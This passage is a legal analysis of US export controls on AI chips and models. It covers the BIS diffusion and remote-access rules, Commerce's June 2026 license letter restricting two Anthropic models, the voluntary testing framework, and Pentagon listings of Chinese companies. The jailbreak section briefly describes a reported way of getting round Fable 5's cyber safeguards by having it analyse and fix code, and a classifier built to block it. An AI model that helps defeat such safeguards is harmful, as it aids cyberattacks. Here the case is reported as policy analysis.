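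A court reviewing the rule under Loper Bright would have had to decide whether model weights are "technology" or "software" under the Act. Commerce had a reasonable case that they are, since a company needs the weights to run a model. But the question was new, so BIS's answer would have had little influence on the court.

### Eighteen months on the books

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that on May 13, two days before companies had to comply, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule. The rule's comment period was still open. BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. According to Kharon, a risk research company, BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

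A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS removed most of it on November 19, 2026. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump officials. The prediction was right about Chinese access to chips but wrong about the worldwide tiers, which the new administration never applied.

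In the meantime, companies that shipped chips to middle-tier countries without a license were breaking a rule that the government had publicly promised not to enforce. The press release announcing this would have made it hard for a later administration to punish them, but the regulations themselves gave them no protection.

The unfinished repeal also made older rules uncertain. Since November 2023, Commerce had required licenses to export advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. The Diffusion Rule replaced those requirements with a worldwide one. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure which version applied, and for a year they had reason to doubt whether the controls still covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example. BIS resolved the question on May 31, 2026, in guidance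 that Crowell & Moring (2026) describe as closing an ambiguity left by the rollback.

Section 4821 barred an APA challenge to Commerce's decision to drop the Diffusion Rule. Without that bar, a plaintiff might have cited the D.C. Circuit's decision to vacate the Environmental Protection Agency's 2017 suspension of parts of a methane rule. The suspension was for only 90 days, but the court held that it amounted to changing the rule. The plaintiff would have had to show that Commerce had suspended the Diffusion Rule as a whole and not merely decided where to spend its enforcement budget. The rule's supporters would also have struggled to show that dropping it injured them.

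### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is also an interim final rule. BIS released it on November 16, and it took effect when the *Federal Register* published it three days later. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce cited the 2018 Act as its authority for skipping notice and comment. An agency without that exemption would have had to show good cause, which would have been hard for a problem that officials had discussed for years.

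A Chinese company barred from buying advanced chips could still rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that Commerce had maintained since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. Commerce reaffirmed that view in 2014.

The new rule keeps most of that position and regulates the chips. Exporters need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to a company that is based, or whose parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, at one data center or several linked ones. A data center's owner also needs a license if it later starts serving such customers above that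 level. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. American companies' operations there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

This design is legally sound for new shipments. The Act also gives Commerce an argument for controlling chips already abroad, because it covers transfers within a foreign country, including changes in an item's end use. BIS has a weaker basis for demanding that data centers already serving Chinese customers obtain a license within 90 days or face "future export restrictions", because those centers may not have shipped anything or changed how they use their chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's statements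 about such earlier arrangements contestable.

The rule removed several license exceptions and the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which nobody had ever enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that it kept both an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

It is also unclear who made the decision. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". In an APA case, a challenger could have asked for the administrative record and argued that Commerce had not used its own judgment. That argument might have failed, because the export control statute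 also gives powers to the President, but Commerce would at least have had to explain itself.

### Speed in both directions

Commerce can adopt or drop a control on chips in days, and a lawsuit is unlikely to stop it from doing either. The Diffusion Rule was safe in court, but the next administration dropped it. Other controls have not lasted even within one administration. In late September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the change.

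The H200, a more capable relative of the H100, had a similar history. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China if the government received a 25% fee. By January 15, 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse such sales with case-by-case review. That change took less than six weeks, while HHS took ten months to remove its model cards.

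The fee might have supported a better ultra vires claim than FedEx's or Changji's. The Act specifically forbids charging a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration avoided the problem by imposing a 25% tariff on imports of the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. Nvidia and AMD, which were best placed to object, also wanted the sales.

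These reversals impose costs on chipmakers and on countries planning data centers, which must decide years in advance where to build. Congress could reduce these costs by writing limits into the statute, as it has done for fees. An agency can also slow its own rule changes by taking comments voluntarily, but it cannot bind a later Secretary, who could still revoke the rule without taking comments or facing court review.

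### Whether Loper Bright matters here

*Loper Bright* has little direct effect on export controls. Under the APA, a cloud company in Singapore arguing that the 2018 Act does not cover remote access could cite Commerce's opinions of 2009 and 2014, since courts applying *Skidmore* give less weight to a position that has changed. It could add that the House passed a bill in 2024 to bring remote access under the Act, which suggests that many members thought the Act did not cover it. Commerce would probably still win on the main control, because the license applies to the chips, but it might lose on the 90-day demand.

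Those arguments would not help in an ultra vires case, because the company would need to find a provision that forbids what Commerce did. Changji also relied on a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the reasons for listing a company, but the court gave it no weight.

Commerce's exemption from APA review has become more valuable since Loper Bright. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit found ultra vires review harder for challengers than review under Chevron, and the end of Chevron deference has widened the gap between ultra vires and APA review. Moloney worries that Loper Bright endangers Commerce's broad use of "national security", but also writes that Entity List decisions "often lack transparency" and face little judicial review. The limited review largely answers that worry, because a court that cannot review a listing under the APA seldom gets to decide independently what the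 statute means, as Loper Bright requires.

A judge might reach that question if the government prosecuted someone for exporting without a license. The defendant could argue that the regulation exceeded the Act, and courts do not defer to prosecutors' readings of criminal laws. Few companies would challenge a rule this way, because a willful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

Courts also have more room to review a rule when the government relies on a different statute. Commerce's 2025 rule against Chinese software in connected cars, for example, rests on the emergency powers statute at issue in *Learning Resources*, and that statute has no equivalent of section 4821. A company that objects to an AI control will therefore first check which law Commerce cited, and Commerce has good reason to cite the 2018 Act.

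## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models and the voluntary framework

The Commerce Department published its chip controls in the *Federal Register*, but in June 2026 it used the same statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to control two AI models through a private letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic shut them down for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

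Commerce lifted the restriction after 18 days, and no court ruled on it. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the launch of its new model at the government's request. As of early December 2026, no statute or published rule required developers to get approval before releasing a model, but the administration had shown it could delay a release without such a requirement.

### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with models that could help people break into computer systems. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The NSA's director would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered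 frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the access period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

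Section 3 of the order says that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only what agencies may do under Section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have from Congress, including Commerce's power over exports. It also states that the order gives nobody a right to sue, a standard clause in executive orders. Anthropic therefore could not have enforced the disclaimer when Commerce demanded a license.

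Lawyers noticed early that the framework might not stay optional. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as voluntary in form but backed by "significant institutional architecture". The Congressional Research Service raised the opposite concern, that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests related to cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix security flaws.

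Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody that night. The European Union, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos earlier that month after weeks of negotiation, lost it within days.

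Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls.

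*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists the three commitments that Lutnick recorded in the June 30 letter. Anthropic would detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". It gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice or hearing.

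### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government has never published its reasons, so its case is known from officials' remarks and press reports. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarizes the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. By that account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the technique could help make a cyber weapon work.

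Semafor reports that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close Chinese links, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The evidence for this is thin. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that one report of a China-linked group using Mythos had a single source, and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

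Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that night, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. After reviewing the Amazon researchers' report, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It says that Commerce's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

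Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had billions of dollars at stake. But outsiders can check its claim about what other public models do. Over 80 cybersecurity executives also argued in an open letter that officials had exaggerated the threat, as Spencer Fane notes. The government has offered no public evidence to the contrary.

Even if Anthropic is right about the tests, the government could have had a reason to act. Hoefer distinguishes two possible standards. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, and Anthropic has a strong case under it. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous capability, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. That standard is defensible, but it would cover nearly every leading model, and no one has reported that Commerce sent a similar letter to other developers. In an ordinary APA case, Commerce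 would have had to choose a standard and explain why it restricted one company's models and not others with similar abilities.

### Is-informed letters

Commerce controls exports in two main ways. It lists sensitive items, such as advanced chips, and requires licenses according to their destination. It also restricts exports of unlisted items that would support dangerous uses or users, such as a foreign weapons program. An exporter may not know that a customer is involved in such a program, so the regulations let Commerce notify an individual company, in an is-informed letter, that a specified export now needs a license. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter, which Commerce does not publish.

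Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict semiconductor exports to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule. In August 2022, for example, the government used a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China, and Commerce published a general rule that October. The Anthropic letter was new in its breadth, covering nearly every foreigner in the world.

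The government's internal process for issuing such letters is also light. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve them, although those departments review ordinary license applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler defended the Anthropic decision as "based on our evaluation of the risks" but said that another part of Commerce assesses models.

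### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce can require a license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. The 2018 Act defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing "technology or source code" to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country.

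Anthropic's engineers can work directly with a model's weights, so Commerce had a good argument that a foreign engineer needed a license. Ordinary users send questions and receive answers, but the weights stay on servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that Commerce would have to stretch its own regulations considerably to treat that exchange as a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that someone's potential access to technology is not a release if nothing reveals the technology, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

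Commerce could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If sharing the running version is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why giving someone access to a model should be a release because distillation is possible.

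Rozenshtein suggests that the government would have a better theory if it treated the model's answers, rather than the model itself, as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that explains how to build one could therefore be an export when a foreigner receives it. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would not easily justify a ban on all use unless Commerce could show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any controlled item that they might help someone make.

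BIS has since weakened its position. Its November 2026 rule largely kept the agency's view of cloud computing and removed the only listed control on model weights. The House passed another bill on remote access in January 2026, but a court would probably give that bill little weight.

Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently what the Act means by an export. The judge might defer to Commerce on the meaning of "release", which the department's own regulations define, because *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) still lets courts defer to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation. But the reading must be the agency's considered official position, and a letter that gives no reasons is poor evidence that it is.

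### A military-intelligence rule applied to every foreigner

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the Harvard essay. One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which restricts exports that would support military intelligence in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The section lets BIS send an is-informed letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" of such use.

The government could argue that this risk depends on where a technology might end up, and that a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to open an account under its own name. Commerce uses similar reasoning for chips going to Malaysia. The government probably relied on this theory, since Lutnick's June 26 letter refers to Commerce's evaluation of "diversion risks".

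Section 744.22 still fits the letter badly. The letter required the same license for a Canadian nurse as for a Chinese officer, and also for the Anthropic staff whom the company would need to repair the safeguards. If the mere chance of diversion is enough, section 744.22 lets Commerce control any product sold to foreigners without adding it to the control list. On June 18, two House members from each party asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the risk finding, the criteria for lifting the restriction, and whether other models with the same ability remained on sale (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

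Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows "interim controls" and gives an is-informed letter as an example. But it applies only to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler testified that no interagency review took place before the letter, which suggests that Commerce had not. Section 4821 does not excuse Commerce from a comment requirement in the export statute itself.

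The same subsection bars Commerce from controlling technology covered by the exceptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, one of which protects "informational materials" such as publications and films. In 2020, two federal judges relied on that exception to block Commerce's restrictions on TikTok. Anthropic could have argued that a model's answers are also informational materials. Commerce would have said that the exception protects finished works, not a system that writes new text on request, and that section 744.22 supported the letter in any case.

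### The one lawsuit

A customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 brought the only known suit. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarizes Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded both the export statute and the emergency powers statute. Legion also raised the informational materials argument.

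Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Shutzer also helped write the firm's commentary criticizing the June 30 letter. The commentary is useful for its quotations but comes from one side of the case.

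Section 4821 would have barred Legion's ordinary APA claims, leaving it constitutional claims and the narrow ultra vires claim on which FedEx and Changji Esquel lost. Legion might have done better, because section 4817 contains an express prohibition of the kind that *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* requires. The government would also have pointed out that the letter did not stop Anthropic from serving American companies. That objection is fairly weak, because courts accept that the government causes an injury when its action predictably leads a third party to inflict it.

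Legion could have tried to continue the case after the controls ended. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot make a case moot by stopping the disputed conduct unless it shows that the conduct is not reasonably likely to recur. Commerce had expressly kept the right to reimpose the license. But Legion wanted access to Fable 5 and had it back, so it had little to gain from further litigation.

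Anthropic had even less reason to sue. It was in daily talks with officials who could restore its product at any moment, and it had confidentially filed to go public. Ignoring the letter and contesting its legality afterward would have risked criminal charges. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over a supply chain risk designation, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) dates to February 27. A first ruling might have taken months, while negotiations took 18 days.

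### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Commerce first eased the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling this "bad news" and promising general availability as soon as possible. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. There is no sign that Commerce sent OpenAI an is-informed letter, and it had little need to two weeks after sending one to Anthropic.

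At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now understood that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stayed outside the voluntary process.

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked Trump to release it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown in mid-October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a developer that joins may still share models with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration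 still had not released the framework in early November.

The tests may need to be secret, since a list of hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help hackers. That does not explain withholding the procedure, the deadlines or the name of the official who decides.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later legislation.

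In early December the White House added deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The government could not fine a company under the Accord for missing either date, but a company that advertises an outside audit and never commissions one may be deceiving its customers, which section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids. If it sells shares, it may also be misleading investors. These laws punish false statements, so a company could avoid liability by announcing that it was leaving the Accord. A later president could also easily abandon the Accord.

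### What a court could review

Commerce's June 12 letter was an order under the APA because it decided a matter for one company. It would easily have passed the test for final agency action. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge an order to restore a wetland because the agency had finished deciding and the order exposed them to penalties. Lutnick's letter was also a finished decision, and it exposed Anthropic to penalties. Only section 4821 prevented ordinary review, so the government had to justify its most coercive step the least.

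No export exemption covers the request to OpenAI, but the request imposed no legal duty, and courts normally do not treat a request as final agency action. The Accord is even less open to review, because the President is not an agency under the APA and a body that only advises the President generally is not one either.

The framework is the best candidate for a binding rule that is voluntary only in name. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a guidance document on air pollution permits because the agency treated it as binding in practice. A developer could argue that the framework works the same way and quote Kessler's threat against companies that stay outside it. The government would answer that nobody has penalized a company under the framework, and that the APA's exception for military and foreign affairs functions would excuse it from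 taking comments anyway. Even if that exception applied, a court could still review whether the framework is reasonable. The challenger's harder problem is that Kessler's threat concerned export powers, so a court might see the framework as optional and the threat as covered by section 4821.

Under section 552 of the APA, an agency may not use an unpublished general policy against someone who did not have actual notice of its terms. A start-up that has never seen the framework could invoke this protection, but the large laboratories that helped design it could not. Anyone can request the document under the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies may withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets.

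The First Amendment is the main limit on informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly urged insurers to cut ties with the NRA and hinted that cooperative firms would face less enforcement. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats against private companies to punish or suppress speech. Kessler's remark about "tools" has some of the features the Court looked for, since it came from an official with power over the companies and described a penalty. But the ruling covers only speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. A developer would have its best claim if officials demanded changes to what a model says about politics, and a weaker one if they asked for time to test whether the model can attack a power grid.

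Users have more trouble suing than developers do. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the government, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. OpenAI's customers would have found causation easier to show, because the company said who had asked for the delay.

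An older case shows how a court might apply the APA to this kind of pressure. In the mid-1970s the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission urged television networks to keep violent and sexual programs out of the early evening, and the networks adopted a "family viewing" policy. In 1976 a federal judge in Los Angeles found that the networks had acted under government pressure and that the commission had violated both the First Amendment and the APA. An appeals court vacated the decision in 1979 because the commission should have considered the complaint first. The ruling is therefore not binding precedent, and challengers have struggled to win similar rulings.

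### Whether it amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues that the administration now runs a licensing system without authority from Congress. In its view, the government sets the standards for models, chooses who may use them early and decides when companies may release them. The group accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that outsiders could not detect favoritism. Officials could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner but not the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested released its own. The group presents these abuses as hypothetical.

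Defenders can point out that developers were already giving the government early access. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years before the June order, so a company that shares a model is not necessarily acting out of fear. A developer that skips the framework breaks no law. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not mean more national security, and Commerce's spokesman presented the two-week turnaround on Mythos as a success. Hoefer, who would prefer a published standard, concedes that governing a new technology often starts with individual cases because rulemaking is too slow to keep up.

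The critics more accurately describe June and early July, when two companies held back models until officials approved them. There is less evidence about the period since then, because the administration has not published the framework or any decisions under it.

The dispute has burdened companies that were not party to it. Spencer Fane now advises buyers of AI services to write contracts that cover a model suddenly becoming unavailable, and to have a substitute ready. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

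An actual licensing system would give developers more protection than they have now. The APA defines a license broadly, to include an agency's "approval" or "other form of permission". When the law requires a license, section 558 obliges the agency to decide within a reasonable time, and usually to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before taking the license away. Developers cannot use section 558 under the voluntary framework, because the government says that no license is required. The June 12 letter did require one, but Anthropic could not use section 558 against it because section 4821 excludes that section. Anthropic's own proposal would close that gap by letting the government block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

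## Pentagon listings of Chinese technology companies

Companies that the Defense Department lists as "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States can sue under the APA. The listings lack the protection from ordinary review that the export statute gave Commerce's letter to Anthropic. In federal court in Washington, D.C., Xiaomi and Luokung won quickly in 2021, before Loper Bright. The sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI lost there in 2025, after Loper Bright, and partly won on appeal in August 2026, but the Pentagon still lists both.

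### What a listing does

Congress created the original list in section 1237 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999, which required the Secretary of Defense to identify "Communist Chinese military companies", at first mainly those that the People's Liberation Army owned or controlled. In 2004 Congress added companies "affiliated with" the army or a Chinese ministry. The Pentagon published no names until 2020. That November, President Trump barred Americans from investing in the listed companies.

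Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 created the Pentagon's current list of Chinese military companies. A company can qualify because the Chinese military owns or controls it, or because it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of having civilian industry and the military share technology. Contributors include companies that knowingly receive certain state science funding or have premises in a military-civil fusion zone. As enacted, the definition of a contributor also covered any other entity the Secretary of Defense considered appropriate. In December 2024 Congress widened the criteria and required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each listing.

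A listing does not by itself prohibit trade, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains. But since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from buying from listed companies or contracting with a firm whose lobbyists also work for one. The Departments of Homeland Security and Energy have similar limits on contracts and grants. From 2027, contractors may not supply the Pentagon with certain products that include listed companies' goods or services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance and Best Value Awards* (2026).

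Private customers often react to a listing before the law requires them to. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) describes how, within weeks of the June 2026 listing of WuXi, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for others, American customers had paused or canceled projects and a supplier had stopped shipments.

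The June 2026 edition of the 1260H list named the largest Chinese AI companies yet. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) includes Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large language models, among the additions. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) counts 188 companies in all, including two other newcomers, the robot maker Unitree and RoboSense, which makes sensors for robots and cars. The Pentagon had posted Alibaba's and Baidu's names in February and withdrawn them within about an hour, without explanation. The June designations stay in force until the Pentagon or a court removes them.

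### Xiaomi and Luokung, 2021

In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, which makes smartphones, and Luokung, a mapping company, under section 1237. It based Xiaomi's listing on the company's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, which have military uses, and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked Xiaomi's listing in March. He noted that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the leaders of an infant formula company and a chili sauce brand, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025).

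Contreras also read the statute narrowly. The Pentagon argued that Xiaomi was "affiliated with" the Chinese state, a phrase that can describe a loose connection. Because the surrounding words concern ownership and control, Contreras required evidence that the state effectively controlled the company. In May he applied the same reading to Luokung and blocked that listing too. The Pentagon then agreed to a final order canceling Xiaomi's designation.

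These companies persuaded a judge to reject the Pentagon's reading while Chevron was still in force, so they did not need Loper Bright to win. Congress later limited the value of their victories. The 2024 amendments to section 1260H define "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association", which does not require control.

### Hesai and DJI in the trial court, 2025

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which map their surroundings with laser pulses and help cars drive themselves. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued. *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DOD Relief*, an article in the trade newsletter WTTL, repeated a *Financial Times* report that government lawyers thought they would lose. That October the Pentagon removed Hesai and immediately listed it again, on four grounds instead of one.

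In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld Hesai's second listing. He needed only one of the four grounds to find that Hesai was a military-civil fusion contributor. The company had built or planned facilities in two industrial zones whose published plans promote cooperation between civilian firms and the military. Hesai objected that Volvo and Amazon Web Services could qualify on the same basis. Friedman replied that the statute covers any company "residing in" such a zone.

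The harder question was what the phrase "to the Chinese defense industrial base" requires. The Pentagon argued that it adds no requirement, or that any product with both civilian and military uses meets it. Hesai argued that it covers only companies that supply the Chinese military or government for defense purposes. Friedman rejected all these readings. The Pentagon's would have made the phrase meaningless, since almost any product can have a military use, while Hesai's did not account for Congress's concern that China's military benefits from civilian innovation. Friedman drew on the Pentagon's own dictionary of military terms, which defines a defense industrial base by what companies can make, and concluded that a company contributes if its technology has "substantial military application", even if the Chinese military never uses its products.

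The Pentagon's evidence on that point was modest. It cited a company profile that does not mention the military and an article about lasers that does not mention Hesai. Its main support was a *Defense One* article on lidar's military uses and Hesai's growth, which the Pentagon added to the administrative record only after Hesai filed its brief. The Pentagon also showed that Hesai had worked on two research projects for Chinese government agencies that promote military-civil fusion. Friedman found this sufficient, partly because courts are "extremely deferential" to agencies on national security.

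DJI came closer to winning in September, when Friedman rejected three of the Pentagon's four grounds for listing it. The Pentagon could show that a state-owned fund held some DJI shares but not how many, and Friedman read "owned" to require some control. The Pentagon inferred an affiliation with the industry ministry from an employee's past research project and DJI's help in drafting a drone safety standard. It also confused two development zones in Xi'an and implied that DJI's headquarters, more than 1,000 miles away in Shenzhen, was in one of them.

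The remaining ground was enough. A Chinese planning agency with military responsibilities had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. DJI pointed out that the some 1,636 centers with this status include makers of dishwashers and sausages. In Xiaomi's case, an award given to 500 entrepreneurs was not sufficient evidence because the Pentagon had to show control, but Section 1260H requires only that a company knowingly receive this kind of assistance. As evidence of military use, Friedman relied on reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies had fitted DJI drones with explosives, although the company forbids combat use.

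None of the rulings in the Hesai, DJI and WuXi cases cites Loper Bright, but Friedman followed its method by interpreting the statute himself. This helped the companies a little, because he rejected the Pentagon's broadest readings and required it to prove control before calling DJI state-owned. But the standard he chose depends on whether a technology's military use is "substantial", and he deferred to the Pentagon's expertise on that question, so a company can win on the statute's meaning and still lose on how the Pentagon applies it.

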